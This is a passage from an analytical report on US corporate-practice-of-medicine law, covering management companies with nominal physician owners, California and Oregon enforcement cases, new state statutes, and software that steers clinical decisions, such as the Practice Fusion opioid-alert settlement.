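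These safeguards seem weak when the company can replace the owner for any reason. The association concedes that a new owner could make managerial changes that eventually give the company what it wants. It also accepts that courts might find a violation in virtually every such case, but it would still have them examine each arrangement on its facts, including who set up the practice, what other interests the managers have, and whether the investors have a history of putting profit first. A community clinic would probably fare better under this test than a private equity firm that had bought and sold a string of practices.

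### Where support becomes control

The California Attorney General takes a stricter view of the same clause. He argues that a right of control is a violation even if the company never uses it, and that owners come under the company's influence once they know it could replace them. A company might reply that its contracts also require it to obey the law, which would bar it from replacing an owner for an improper reason. The Attorney General answers that a specific contract term prevails over a general one. If an arrangement has no replacement clause, he too would look at all the circumstances, so his dispute with the doctors' association is mainly about whether the clause alone makes a contract unlawful. The association found no earlier binding decision on that question.

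Two California appeals show how courts have dealt with the rest of the arrangement. In *Epic Medical Management v. Paquette* (2015), the court upheld a contract under which the company leased the offices, provided equipment and handled billing, marketing and accounting, while the doctor kept full control of medical decisions. In *Discovery Radiology* (2023), the managers chose the doctors, set their caseloads and pay, selected the equipment and made the billing decisions. The management company's lay owner had also created the professional corporation and recruited its physician owners, who took no part in running it. The court found that the managers had practised medicine unlawfully, which did not require them to examine patients.

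Equipment and billing feature in both cases, so a list of forbidden subjects can't settle the matter. An earlier California decision, *Marik v. Superior Court* (1987), illustrates this with the purchase of a radiology machine. The price and likely income are business questions, but the type of machine depends on what the doctors treat and what the operators can do. The Medical Board of California says doctors may consult managers on such decisions but must keep the final responsibility or approval. That works if the doctor is in a position to refuse, but a nominal owner who works for the management company may approve whatever it proposes.

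Regulators therefore look for contract terms and money flows that make refusal unlikely. In 2011 the California board's warning signs included contracts that stopped doctors from voting or selling their shares without the company's permission, and services agreements that the company could assign to whoever bought all or nearly all of its assets. According to DLA Piper, North Carolina's medical board looks for limits on the doctor's control of medical records and bank accounts, and compares a practice's total revenue with the profit its owner may keep. The owner in the worked example keeps 1% of revenue, which might well prompt questions.

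Since July 2026, Vermont's Act 133 has barred private equity groups and hedge funds from controlling matters such as clinical standards, staffing levels, prices and the choice of equipment. Other unlicensed companies may still provide administrative services, but licensed clinicians must keep ultimate responsibility for clinical decisions, and the services must not amount to control in practice.

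Some terms can stay in narrower form. The California Attorney General's settlement with Carbon Health bars loan terms that force practices to borrow only from the management company at above-market rates, but it allows the company a first-priority lien with the restrictions a conventional lender would impose. DLA Piper suggests limiting the events that allow an owner's replacement, and either naming the successor in advance or letting the practice's own licensed decision-makers choose one. A company could then protect its investment if an owner died, without being able to punish an owner for their decisions.

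Reforms like these would give the owner in the worked example a cheaper loan and more security, but the 35% fee would remain. The Medical Board of California already bars managers from deciding how many patients a doctor must see. To show that the fee had the same effect, a regulator would have to work out what the company's services were worth and how much of the clinic's shortfall came from overcharging.

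## What have the private equity cases shown?

Four disputes in California since 2021 have challenged arrangements like the one in the worked example, in which a company with outside investors runs a practice that the law bars it from owning. One ended after the company left the state. Two ended in settlements in which the company admitted nothing. The fourth led to a ruling against the company, which appealed. Private equity firms backed three of the companies, and the other, Carbon Health, raised venture capital.

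### The emergency doctors' suit against Envision

In August 2021, Placentia Linda Hospital hired a medical group affiliated with Envision to staff its emergency department. The previous group's management company, an Envision rival called the American Academy of Emergency Medicine Physician Group (AAEM-PG), lost the business and sued Envision that December. AAEM-PG asked for court orders against Envision's practices but not for damages.

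The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss* (2022) sets out AAEM-PG's allegations. The chief executive of Premier, the medical group that won the contract, was also a senior vice president at Envision's Florida headquarters and an officer of more than a hundred other Envision affiliates. None of Premier's officers had a California medical licence. Envision decided which doctors to hire, what to pay them, when they worked and how many patients they saw. It negotiated with insurers and chose the billing codes, and the doctors could not see what it billed in their names. AAEM-PG also alleged that Envision won emergency contracts through a kickback, by accepting smaller hospital subsidies for its anaesthesia groups.

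Another allegation, more directly about treatment, was that Envision issued "red rules" and "evidence-based pathways" for patient care, then sent doctors reports comparing their performance with its standards. AAEM-PG called this a form of clinical oversight. Such protocols are hard to judge from the outside because they can spread good practice, raise revenue, or do both.

Envision sought dismissal on two main grounds, one of which was that the Medical Board of California, not a court, should decide the matter. The judge disagreed, because the board usually disciplines individual doctors, and nothing suggested that it could analyze the contracts of a multi-billion-dollar company. At the hearing, the two sides had struggled even to describe how a board inquiry would begin.

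Envision also argued that AAEM-PG had never alleged that anyone other than a doctor owned the medical groups. The judge said this missed the point because AAEM-PG's theory was that Envision controlled the groups, whoever owned them. He agreed with the California Medical Association that some of the allegations, if proven, would show "classic" violations. A licensed owner on paper was therefore not enough to end the case. But at that stage a judge must assume the plaintiff's allegations are true, and AAEM-PG never had to prove them.

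Envision filed for bankruptcy in May 2023, and accounts conflict on how this affected the suit. AAEM's *Envision Lawsuit*, a timeline from the plaintiff's side, reports that the court allowed the case to continue. The headline of an August 2023 alert from the law firm Holland & Knight says the bankruptcy court had stayed it. The accounts could both be correct if they describe different months.

The case never reached trial. *Friendly PC Model Survives in California After Envision Healthcare Litigation Settlement* (Watkins, Saran and Ivey, 2024) reports that AAEM-PG dropped it in July 2024. By then Envision had stopped operating in California and signed a confidential settlement. According to AAEM, Envision also agreed not to enforce its restrictive covenants against doctors. Envision still denied the allegations.

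AAEM calls the result a "decisive victory", while Watkins and colleagues conclude that the nominal owner model remains viable in California. These views are compatible because the plaintiff got its competitor out of the state, but no court had ruled on whether the contracts were lawful, so other companies with the same contracts could continue operating.

### Art Center and the power to replace an owner

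In *Art Center Holdings*, a judge did rule on the contracts. Women's Care Enterprises, a management company with private equity investors, bought 51% of a fertility practice in California from its doctors in 2019, according to *California attorney general defends state ban on corporate practice of medicine* (Becker's Physician Leadership). The company later used its power under the contracts to replace the practice's owner because it wanted another doctor fired.

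In April 2024 a Los Angeles judge found that the company had practised medicine without a licence. Ropes & Gray's *California AG Challenges the Enforceability of Succession Agreements in CPOM Models* (2026) quotes the judge's objection that the company could take the practice from an owner it disagreed with and give it to a doctor it preferred. The judge ordered a receivership, which puts a court-appointed manager in charge, so that the shares and control could return to the original owner.

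Lawyers disagree about how much the judge decided. Watkins, Saran and Franco (2026) read the ruling narrowly in *California Attorney General Files Amicus Brief Scrutinizing Continuity Agreements*. In their view, the company broke the law because it used its power over what the judge saw as a clinical matter. On that reading, a company could presumably still replace an owner for stealing from the practice. But the judge also wrote that "even the presence of such agreements" breaks the law, because doctors must obey the company or lose their shares. Benesch considers this conclusion more significant for lawyers who draft these contracts.

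In his brief of March 2026, the California Attorney General supports the broad reading. He argues that a reserved power counts as control even if the company never uses it, relying on two lines of earlier cases. In *Epic*, the appeal court said the test was whether a lay party "exercises or has retained the right to exercise control" over a doctor's practice. In *Steinsmith* (2000), another court held that lay owners of a clinic had practised medicine unlawfully even though they handled only its business affairs. If the power to replace an owner amounts to ownership, as the Attorney General argues, nobody needs to show that the company misused that power.

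Neither line of cases settles the matter. The *Epic* court upheld the particular contract before it, and the lay owners in *Steinsmith* openly owned their clinic. The Attorney General still has to persuade the court that power over the owner is the same as power over the practice. He argues that because the owner hires the doctors and makes the practice's other decisions, a company that can remove the owner has power over all those decisions.

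In the brief, the California Attorney General also argues that these contracts are void or voidable, and that a doctor who owns a practice under one is aiding the company's violation, while describing the same doctor as under the company's undue influence. This could make nominal owners hesitate to report the company, since doing so might mean admitting to an offence.

The Attorney General supports neither side because the doctors and the company have both asked the appeal court for a more permissive standard than the trial judge applied. His brief is not binding. The court may not reach his argument, since the company is directly challenging the receivership order, as AMA's *Private equity firing wrongly crossed into practicing medicine* explains. The appeal was still pending on 31 July 2026, according to DLA Piper.

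The choice between the readings will determine what a regulator has to prove. On the broad reading, an investigator needs only the contract. On the narrow one, the investigator has to show why the company replaced the owner, and the company can offer a business reason. The ousted owner in *Art Center* was willing to fight in court. If that owner had given in and fired the other doctor, the owner would have kept the shares, and there might have been no case.

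### The Carbon Health settlement

Eren Bali, an engineer with no medical training, co-founded Carbon Health in 2015 with a doctor and two others to build software for medical records and billing. He then opened a clinic inside the company's headquarters to test the software. On paper, the doctor was the clinic's sole owner. By 2026 the company ran more than 80 clinics in eight states, 54 of them in California. Investors had put in $36.5 million by mid-2019 and nearly $600 million more to pay for the expansion.

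The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* relies heavily on contracts that gave the management company complete authority over advertising, negotiations with insurers, the choice of medical equipment, and the hiring, firing and pay of clinicians. The contracts also let the company choose a new owner for each practice.

The state had other evidence that the company used this authority. In March 2023, the management company's directors discussed cutting clinical staff and increasing the complexity of billing, and in June they discussed clinicians' performance and incentives. Bali had told *Inc.* magazine in 2021 that "we're going to own the clinics". In its bankruptcy case, the management company described itself as a leading provider of urgent and primary care, ignoring the separate practices that were supposed to provide it.

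These statements are embarrassing, but they are weaker evidence than the contracts. A founder may talk loosely to a magazine. The minutes prove that the directors discussed clinical staffing, but a company that lends money to clinics has reasons to discuss their largest cost. California maintains that only a licensed doctor may make staffing decisions of this kind, so the state would have had to show at trial that the directors made them and didn't just discuss them.

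Carbon Health filed for bankruptcy during the investigation and settled with the California Attorney General in June 2026, subject to court approval. The specific harms to patients described in *Attorney General Bonta Announces First-of-Its-Kind Settlement with Carbon Health* (2026) were financial. Staff wrongly told some patients that their insurance covered the clinic, which led to unexpected bills, and the company charged some people twice for the same service.

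The announcement also states that a management company will no longer be able to control the practices. The California Attorney General's *[Proposed] Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2026) is less clear. It bans contracts that give a management company "complete authority" over advertising, insurers, equipment and clinical staff, which leaves open whether a company could have nearly complete authority. It also bans options that let the company acquire shares in a practice "for its own account", but the options in the complaint transferred the shares to a doctor the company chose, not to the company. These are only examples under a general ban on corporate practice, so the state could still object to options like those in the complaint. To succeed, it would have to win the argument it is making in *Art Center*.

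The penalty is also smaller than the settlement's $4.5 million face value suggests, because $4,025,000 of it is an unsecured claim in the bankruptcy, and holders of such claims often recover only part of what they are owed. The company must pay another $375,000 in full, and Bali must pay $100,000, so the state can count on $475,000. Neither admitted liability. The company's lawyers write in Foley & Lardner's *California Attorney General Escalates Attack on PC-MSO Model* that a court might have reached a different result. They have an interest in that view, but no judge has contradicted it.

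### The Aspen Dental settlement

Aspen Dental's management company, which private equity firms own, supports more than a thousand dental offices. It entered California in 2019 and opened 19 offices there. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Announces Settlement with Aspen Dental* (2026), it chose, bought and equipped these offices itself, down to the artwork in the bathrooms, instead of contracting with existing practices as a support company normally would. It also paid hygienists a bonus for selling clear teeth-straightening aligners, $50 for a sale to a new patient and $100 for a sale to an existing one.

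Of the four cases, the bonus is the clearest example of money tied to a particular treatment. It gave hygienists a reason to recommend aligners whether or not patients needed them. The company settled in May 2026 without admitting the allegations, so California did not have to show that any patient bought aligners unnecessarily.

The terms in the California Attorney General's *Stipulation for Entry of Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2026) are much more detailed than Carbon Health's. Aspen may not pay a practice's staff for boosting a practice's sales, and may pay its own staff for this only under a narrow exception. It may not evaluate clinicians, set their pay or stop them from working elsewhere. At a practice, it may discuss a particular patient's treatment only with the owner, unless there is a complaint, an injury or an appointment to arrange. Aspen may schedule a type of appointment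 only after a dentist at the practice, or a hygienist for cleanings and other hygiene visits, has stated in writing how long that type takes.

That last term and some of the financial terms would have helped the owner in the worked example, who wanted longer visits but could not afford them. Aspen cannot base its fees on a practice's revenue, sales or profits. This alone might not be enough, because a flat fee of the same size would have left that owner even worse off. But Aspen must also renegotiate its services and fees with every owner each year, and the contract ends if they can't agree. An owner who leaves can buy the equipment at market value and keep the premises, provided the landlord agrees to release Aspen from the lease. Owners who can leave with their practices intact have a much better chance of refusing a bad fee.

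Aspen may lend to an owner only when the practice can't cover its expenses, and it must charge interest of at least 4% *a month*, or 48% a year before compounding. This minimum might be a drafting error, or the state might have wanted to make the loans unattractive. Either way, it is odd given that the Carbon Health settlement limits expensive loans.

Some lawyers think the state obtained more than the law requires. Holland & Knight (2026) suggests that parts of the Attorney General's position may go beyond current California law. Hinshaw & Culbertson's *A New Era of Compliance Standards for California DSOs and MSOs* (2026) notes that a state statute expressly allows some percentage fees, which Aspen has now given up. A company can agree to stricter terms to end a case, and its competitors don't have to follow them.

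Aspen must pay $2 million in penalties and $300,000 in restitution. The restitution goes to patients who paid for an exam that Aspen had advertised as free or who bought an electric toothbrush as part of a bundle. None of it compensates patients for unnecessary treatment. A monitor, the dentist Cristin Kearns, will check compliance with most of the terms for 36 months at Aspen's expense, with access to the practices' records and staff.

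Aspen's history gives some reason to want a monitor. AGD's *Aspen Dental Agrees to $3.5 Million Settlement in Massachusetts* (2023) reports that Aspen paid New York $450,000 in 2015, after the state's attorney general concluded that it had broken the corporate practice rule and split fees unlawfully. Aspen also had to change its operations there so that it did not dictate care. The payment was less than a thousandth of the company's annual revenue, which was $645 million according to the New York Attorney General's statement, reposted by TDMR. Four years later Aspen opened in California and, if the state's allegations are right, took control of dental offices there too.

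### What private equity ownership does to patients

The four cases concern who controlled the practices. Researchers have also studied how patients fare after private equity firms buy the places where they get care. The California Attorney General cites several of these studies in his *Art Center* brief.

In a 2023 *JAMA* study, Kannan and colleagues compared Medicare patients in hospitals that private equity firms had bought with patients in hospitals the firms had not bought. Patients in the purchased hospitals had 25.4% more hospital-acquired adverse events, such as falls and bloodstream infections from central lines, the tubes that deliver drugs into large veins. In 2025, Kannan and colleagues reported in *Annals of Internal Medicine* that death rates had risen in the purchased hospitals' emergency departments. Gupta and colleagues found that private equity ownership of nursing homes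 raised residents' mortality by 11%.

All three are relative increases. A 25.4% rise in an event that affects one patient in a thousand adds about one case per four thousand patients, while the same rise in a common event would affect many more. The Attorney General gives no baseline rates, and no figure at all for the emergency deaths.

He is also arguing a case, and in his heading he claims without qualification that corporate involvement harms care, which goes further than the broadest study he cites. Borsa and colleagues reviewed 55 studies from eight countries for the *BMJ* in 2023. They found "mixed impacts" on quality, with more evidence of harm than of improvement. They found more consistent evidence that private equity ownership went with higher costs for patients or insurers. In the Attorney General's other examples, prices rose by 11% after acquisitions in dermatology, gastroenterology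 and ophthalmology, and by 70% in neonatology, the care of newborns.

Rooke-Ley and colleagues noted, however, that some studies of fertility clinics, the type of practice in *Art Center*, report better outcomes under private equity. These results show that investors' money does not always make care worse, though good average results wouldn't excuse a company that removed an owner over a clinical disagreement.

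The hospital studies measure what changes when the owner wants high returns within a few years, not what happens when a company breaks the corporate practice rule. A private equity firm can lawfully own a hospital in many states, and the hospitals in the comparison group had owners and budgets too. The Attorney General attributes the worse results to cost-cutting, such as reducing staff or closing less profitable services like obstetrics. A nurse with too many patients may miss a fall even if no manager has told a doctor what to do.

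To find out whether breaking the rule harms patients, researchers would need to compare practices that have nominal owners with similar practices run by their doctors. Of the studies in the brief, the neonatology study by Yu and colleagues may come closest to this comparison, because it looked at companies that manage physicians. Its title indicates that it examined clinical outcomes as well as prices, but the Attorney General cites only the prices.

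The hospital research gives good reason to think that an owner's financial goals can affect patients, which is the concern behind the ban on lay control. It can't show that a ban would prevent this, or how much difference one manager's instruction makes.

### Which kinds of control leave evidence

Regulators can most easily prove control that is written into contracts. A company that wants to replace a practice's owner or stop the practice from borrowing elsewhere needs an agreement that a court will enforce, so it has to put the terms in writing. It can still make them hard to find. AAEM-PG alleged that Envision made doctors sign nondisclosure agreements covering their own employment terms. But an attorney general who opens an investigation can usually get the documents.

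Bonuses also leave good evidence. Aspen had to count the aligners each hygienist sold and pay a bonus for them, and the payments show which treatment the company wanted to sell.

A dismissal leaves a different kind of evidence because the person dismissed has a reason to sue. Morris, Manning & Martin's *Recent Lawsuit Part Of Larger Push* describes a Missouri case in which a doctor alleged that a management company had fired him for raising concerns about staffing. Although he sued for wrongful dismissal, the appeal court's opinion also described how the company used separate subsidiaries to get around the ban on owning medical practices. In such cases, both sides can agree that the doctor lost the job but dispute the reason.

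Targets for staffing, billing and patient numbers are harder to use as evidence. They leave plenty of records, but an efficient clinic's records may look the same as those of a clinic under improper pressure. This is why the Carbon Health minutes were suggestive but not conclusive.

There may be no record when an owner gives up a plan without being told to, as in the worked example. The Attorney General's argument in *Art Center* would avoid this problem by letting a regulator prove only that the owner had power over clinical decisions, without proving what the owner would otherwise have done. This approach would not work for AI systems, because every deployer can rewrite its system's instructions and so has that power.

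The Aspen settlement partly covers software. If Aspen supplies a practice with an automated treatment-planning system, the system must list each product and service separately, and the patient must sign the plan before any work begins. Patients must also be told that they can turn down individual items unless the clinician judges that the items belong together. These terms would help a patient notice an unwanted toothbrush in a bundle, but they do not govern how the system chooses which treatments to list.

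Aspen therefore may not talk to a hygienist about what a particular patient should buy, but it may provide the software that drafts the patient's treatment plan. If Aspen set the software to favour expensive treatments, the state could argue that this broke the ban on encouraging clinicians to sell, but it would first have to find the setting. The judgment gives the monitor access to the practices' records and to Aspen's employees, but it does not mention how the software is configured.

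## Who enforces the rule, and why has it been enforced so seldom?

No medical board brought any of the four California cases, although boards decide who may practise medicine. A board can investigate a clinician and suspend or revoke their licence, but it has no such power over a management company, which has no licence. An attorney general can sue the company itself, obtain its documents, and ask a court for penalties and changes to its contracts. But the office also handles fraud, pollution and price-fixing, and can take on only a limited number of cases that depend on hundreds of pages of contracts.

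Insurers can enforce the rule by refusing to pay. In *State Farm v. Mallela* (2005), New York's highest court let car insurers withhold payment from medical practices that lay people secretly controlled through nominal owners. This threatens a company's income directly, and insurers already employ people to investigate suspicious bills. But they have much less reason to object when a company makes its doctors skimp on care, since that saves the insurer money too.

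A business partner can ask a court to void a contract because it breaks the rule, as Dr Berlin did when he wanted to escape his promise not to compete. Such disputes expose contracts that regulators might never have seen. But they arise only when the partners fall out, because a partner who is doing well from an unlawful arrangement has no reason to sue over it.

Clinicians can complain to a board, and in Oregon and Vermont they can now sue over the company's control of the practice. Patients can also complain, or sue for malpractice if they are injured, but few know who controls their clinic.

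### What North Carolina's figures count

The best available figures come from the North Carolina Medical Board's *Are you aiding in the unlicensed practice of medicine?*, a 2026 podcast episode. The board opens 30 to 40 investigations a year that are mainly about corporate practice violations. Most end without public action, though DLA Piper cites the number as a sign of active enforcement. Marcus Jimison, a lawyer at the board for 23 years, explains that some allegations turn out to be wrong. If the board finds a violation but no other problem, it usually works with the parties in private to correct it. It takes public action in perhaps a handful of cases a year, mostly when it also finds something like billing fraud or dangerous care.

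Comparable figures from other states are hard to find. DLA Piper's review of enforcement around the country gives an annual caseload only for North Carolina. Counting published disciplinary orders would miss the cases that boards resolve in private.

The North Carolina cases also cover a narrow part of medicine. Jimison says they typically involve cosmetic clinics known as med spas, weight-loss clinics and men's health clinics, which mostly don't take insurance. A patient, an unhappy employee or a competitor complains, and the investigator asks who owns the practice. One nominal owner had to ask the investigator for directions to his own practice. Another practice took in more than $1 million while its owner received $12,000 a year, close to the 1% of revenue that the owner kept in the worked example.

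These arrangements are crude. It would be much harder to catch a national management company by asking who the boss is if its nominal owner were a senior doctor and an experienced law firm had drafted its contracts.

### Why the board's main sanction misses the company

When the North Carolina board finds a violation that the parties can't fix, it gives the clinician a set number of days to "disassociate" from the practice, and it can discipline a clinician who stays. A med spa that can't find another licensee then has to close. Jimison says practices close "not infrequently".

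If an owner loses their licence, a larger company can usually use its contract to replace them. The sanction could therefore end the doctor's career but leave the company with little more than some paperwork to do. Jimison recalls a call from an office manager who asked how long the clinic had to "hire a new owner" because its nominal owner had just quit.

The threat to their licence also discourages the people who know most from coming forward. The North Carolina Medical Board says a clinician who helps to run a lay-owned practice in the state may be committing a misdemeanour. Jimison says the board doesn't blame doctors merely for not knowing the rule, and many who answer job advertisements don't know it. But a nominal owner who has collected $1,000 a month for signing papers can't expect much sympathy.

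Doctors who are only employees have less to fear from the board but more from the company, because they may lose their jobs and still be bound by a non-compete clause. The preamble to the Oregon Legislature's *Senate Bill 951* (2025), as introduced, accused some companies of using non-compete, nondisclosure and non-disparagement agreements to "stifle reporting". Employees may also have little to report, since they feel the pressure to see more patients but may never have seen the contracts that create it.

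### Three new statutes

Oregon and California passed laws in 2025, and Vermont followed in 2026. All three list specific kinds of control that a company may not have. They differ more in which companies they cover and who can enforce them.

| | Oregon SB 951 | California SB 351 | Vermont Act 133 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Any company that manages a medical practice for pay under a written agreement, with exemptions | Private equity groups and hedge funds involved with medical or dental practices | Private equity groups and hedge funds involved with health care facilities |
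| Conduct barred | Owning most of a practice it manages, voting the practice's shares, or having de facto control over matters such as staffing, visit length, clinical standards, coding and prices | Interfering with judgment on tests, referrals, treatment and workload; controlling matters such as records, coding and equipment | Much the same as California, plus control of clinical standards, staffing levels and prices |
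| Who may sue | Clinicians and practices that lose money or property | The attorney general | Aggrieved health care providers |
| Remedies | Damages, including punitive damages; injunctions; legal fees; offending contract terms are void | Injunctions and other equitable remedies; legal fees; offending contract terms are void | Damages; equitable relief; costs and legal fees |
| Start date | January 2026 for new companies and practices, January 2029 for existing ones | January 2026 | July 2026 |

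Oregon's law covers the widest range of owners. A management company doesn't need private equity backing to fall under it (Reed Smith, 2025). An insurer's subsidiary such as Optum could be covered in Oregon, but the new bans in California and Vermont would probably not cover it because it is neither a private equity group nor a hedge fund. California's older rule would still apply to it, because the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 351* (2025) expressly leaves that rule in place.

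The Oregon law also has large exemptions. Its limits on management companies don't apply to contracts with hospitals, nursing homes and many mental health providers. Telemedicine companies with no clinic in the state are exempt from the limits on owning and voting shares, but not from the ban on de facto control.

The sponsors of SB 951 originally wanted to punish violations under Oregon's Unlawful Trade Practices Act, which the state's attorney general enforces. The version in force lets clinicians and practices sue instead. The Oregon Legislature's *House Bill 3410* (2025), which amended SB 951 a few weeks after it passed, sets the conditions for suing. The clinician or practice must have suffered an "ascertainable loss of money or property", and the defendant must be a management company they have a contract with, or one of its owners or staff. A doctor whose company makes her rush her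 patients but still pays her full salary may have no loss to claim.

Vermont has fewer requirements for suing. Under the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to clinical decision making* (2026), an "aggrieved" provider can seek a court order as well as damages, and the act doesn't expressly require a financial loss. A California doctor can't sue under SB 351, but could use it as a defence if their company tried to enforce an offending term, because the statute makes those terms void.

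None of the three statutes gives patients a right to sue, which leaves a gap when a patient gets advice without a clinician. None mentions AI either. Some of the wording could cover software, because Oregon and Vermont bar companies from setting "clinical standards or policies", and Vermont counts software among "health care services". But the statutes protect clinicians' decisions, and a program's advice may not count as a clinician's decision.

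The laws do make it safer for clinicians to speak. SB 351 bars contracts that stop clinicians from commenting on quality of care or on how investors increase revenue. Oregon voids most nondisclosure and non-disparagement agreements between clinicians and management companies. Once a doctor has left, however, the company can enforce the agreement again, except against a good-faith report of lawbreaking to a hospital or a public authority. A former employee can therefore report lawbreaking to the medical board but may not be able to tell a newspaper about it.

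Oregon also limits contracts that let a company choose a practice's next owner. The company may still use them after events such as the owner's death, disability or loss of licence, or if the practice breaches its management contract. The exception for breach could remove much of the protection. In the worked example, longer visits would have left the clinic unable to pay its bills. If it had missed a management fee payment, the company might have been entitled to replace the owner, and the new law would have allowed it.

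VTDigger reports that an earlier version of Vermont's bill would have banned private equity and hedge funds from the state's health care system. The act allows them to stay, but requires most health care facilities and management companies to report by March 2027 whether such investors have a stake in them. Those with such investors must also name their owners and controllers. Much of this will be public, so a doctor or a journalist could look up who owns or controls a clinic. The penalty for knowingly failing to report is $50 a day, up to $10,000 a year, which a large company could easily afford. The penalty for a material misrepresentation can reach $25,000. Companies that serve Vermont only through telehealth don't have to report.

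### The first test in Oregon

The first major case under SB 951 began with a hospital contract, as the Envision case had. Eugene Emergency Physicians, a local group of 41 clinicians, had staffed emergency departments in and around Eugene for 35 years. In February 2026 the hospital system PeaceHealth told the group that ApolloMD, an Atlanta staffing company, would replace it. Because ApolloMD could not practise medicine in Oregon, a new practice called Lane Emergency Physicians would supply the doctors.

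The local group sued in March, according to Becker's *ED physicians sue to block PeaceHealth-ApolloMD contract*. Eugene Emergency Physicians' *Plaintiffs Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) calls the new practice a "front organization". Local residents, including a parent who testified at the hearing, joined the doctors as plaintiffs.

Judge Mustafa Kasubhai heard nearly 30 hours of testimony and argument in federal court, and focused on whether ApolloMD would control the new practice. ApolloMD and the practice had no written contracts with each other. The judge said this allowed ApolloMD to hide its control, according to *Oregon and California put corporate medicine to the test* (2026) by the Private Equity Stakeholder Project, a group critical of private equity. He called the arrangement "a handshake and a wink" that did not comply with the law. Lookout Eugene-Springfield (2026) reports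 that he also called it a "shell game" and said he believed ApolloMD's chief executive and the new practice's owner had lied under oath.

In the California cases, the contracts were the strongest evidence of control. In Oregon, the lack of contracts made the judge suspicious, and he needed live witnesses to find out how the arrangement would work. A board investigator working from documents might have found nothing.

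PeaceHealth gave up the plan in May, before the judge ruled on whether to block it, and later signed a three-year contract with the local group for two of its three hospitals in the area. Ben Bowman, the legislator who drafted SB 951, said that "Oregon's law worked". The law certainly helped, and the judge remarked that the basis for the agreement had developed on the witness stand.

But PeaceHealth was under pressure from several directions. All 41 clinicians had refused to work for ApolloMD for at least 90 days, which threatened to leave a busy trauma centre short of staff. More than 6,800 people had signed a petition. *With ApolloMD out, PeaceHealth changes its plan, signals a reunion* (Eckert, 2026) adds that the governor and the speaker of the Oregon House had met PeaceHealth's managers and urged them to reverse the decision. A few doctors at a small clinic could not expect that kind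 of support.

The settlement also left open two questions about SB 951. The law defines a management company as one that provides services "under a written agreement", so read literally, a company could escape it by putting nothing in writing. It is also unclear whether the local group could have claimed damages under SB 951, because the law lets practices sue their own management company and ApolloMD was the group's rival.

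The most direct allegation about patient care in the dispute concerned the hospital. Doctors accused PeaceHealth's top executive in Oregon of trying to dictate treatment against clinicians' judgment, and PeaceHealth put him on leave in April. SB 951's limits on management companies are not aimed at a hospital's own executives.

### The bills that failed, and the case against them

Supporters want other states to copy Oregon, and Michigan Public (2026) reports that legislators in Rhode Island and New Mexico are considering similar laws. But North Carolina's Senate Bill 570, which would have barred doctors who own a practice from also owning shares in its management company alongside investors who are not doctors, failed in June 2026. According to DLA Piper, similar proposals have failed in recent sessions in four other states: LD 2199 in Maine, HF 2779 in Minnesota, SB 666 in New Hampshire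 and SB 5387 in Washington.

An earlier version of SB 951 failed in the Oregon Senate in 2024, but the bill returned in 2025 and won some Republican votes in both chambers, according to The Lund Report's *Bill aimed at barring corporate meddling in patients' medical care passes Legislature* (2025).

In September 2026, Democrats in Congress proposed a national version, the Stop Corporate Takeovers of Physicians Act. It would bar companies from owning or controlling medical practices, or employing their clinicians, unless clinicians held a majority of both the shares and the board seats. It would exempt nonprofits and certain hospitals. Legal 500's *Proposed Federal Legislation Would Significantly Expand Corporate Practice Of Medicine Restrictions Nationwide* (2026) expects the bill to face substantial political and legal obstacles.

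The AMA moved in the same direction in June 2026. In a new policy, it said that "actively practicing" doctors should own the majority of a medical practice and have the final word on clinical decisions and on operational decisions that affect care. That would rule out a chief medical officer who owns dozens of practices on paper but treats no patients. The AMA also called for more openness about ownership and management contracts, and opposed non-compete, nondisclosure and non-disparagement clauses that keep doctors from using their judgment or reporting unsafe conditions.

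The policy goes further than the AMA's 1977 standards, which allowed doctors to work under contract. Critics could fairly object that majority ownership protects doctors' incomes as well as their judgment. The policy has no legal force, though legislators may borrow from it.

The industry's main objection is financial. DLA Piper, which advises such companies, warns that lenders may see more risk in a practice if the management company can't choose its next owner or take a share of its revenue. Borrowing would then cost more, practices would spend more on lawyers, and private investment in health care might shrink. This is plausible, since lenders asked for many of these terms.

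The American Economic Liberties Project, which supports SB 951, says some companies went further and threatened to close practices while Oregon's legislators were debating it. The group took the threat seriously enough to urge the state to expand community clinics and clinician-run practices. PeaceHealth also cited access in defending the move to ApolloMD, pointing out that yearly visits to its main emergency department had risen from about 55,000 to a projected 80,000.

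It is too early to tell whether the new laws will reduce access to care. Oregon's limits do not apply to existing management companies and practices until January 2029, so most of the companies that predicted closures have not yet had to change their contracts.

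## Does present law reach a company that steers care through software?

The new statutes in Oregon, California and Vermont, like the corporate practice rule they build on, protect decisions that clinicians make. A company that works through software can leave its clinicians with fewer decisions, or none, so the rule's protection broadly weakens as the software does more of the work. A company whose software treats patients without a clinician may also break the ban on practising medicine without a licence, but neither that ban nor the corporate practice rule depends on whose interest the software serves.

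### Software that advises a doctor

The corporate practice rule protects a doctor who reads a program's advice and then makes her own decision. If the clinic chain in the opening example ordered its doctors to accept whatever the software recommended, that would be a familiar form of lay control. The rule is harder to apply when the software merely recommends the chain's own imaging centre, because the doctor can still refuse. The decision remains hers, even if someone has misled her.

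Practice Fusion, a company that supplied electronic health records, took money to influence doctors through its software. The software could show an alert while a doctor had a patient's record open, prompting the doctor to consider a particular treatment. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, the company asked an opioid maker for nearly $1 million to create an alert about pain, promoting it as a good investment because it would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. The opioid maker's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it.

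The department alleged that drug companies had shaped other alerts too, by choosing the clinical guidelines behind them, setting the criteria for when they appeared, and sometimes writing their text. Such choices can increase drug sales without any false statement appearing on the screen. For example, a sponsor might pick whichever of several respectable guidelines most favours its drug, or have the alert appear for patients with mild pain as well as severe pain. The alerts did not always reflect accepted medical standards, and doctors wrote many prescriptions after seeing them between 2014 and 2019.

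In January 2020 Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million. Covington's *Electronic Health Record Company Settles Department of Justice Kickback Probe* (2020) notes that this was the Justice Department's first criminal action against an electronic health records company, and that the opioid maker was identified in the settlement only as "Pharma Co. X". Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, pleaded guilty later that year to charges that included paying Practice Fusion.

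Practice Fusion paid about $145 million in total, but not all of it was for selling influence. The criminal fine was $25.4 million, and the company also forfeited the nearly $1 million it had received. The remaining $118.6 million settled civil claims. Some of these were unrelated to alerts and were that the company had misrepresented its software's features to get federal certification. Practice Fusion admitted the opioid scheme, but the claims about thirteen other sponsored alerts remained allegations.

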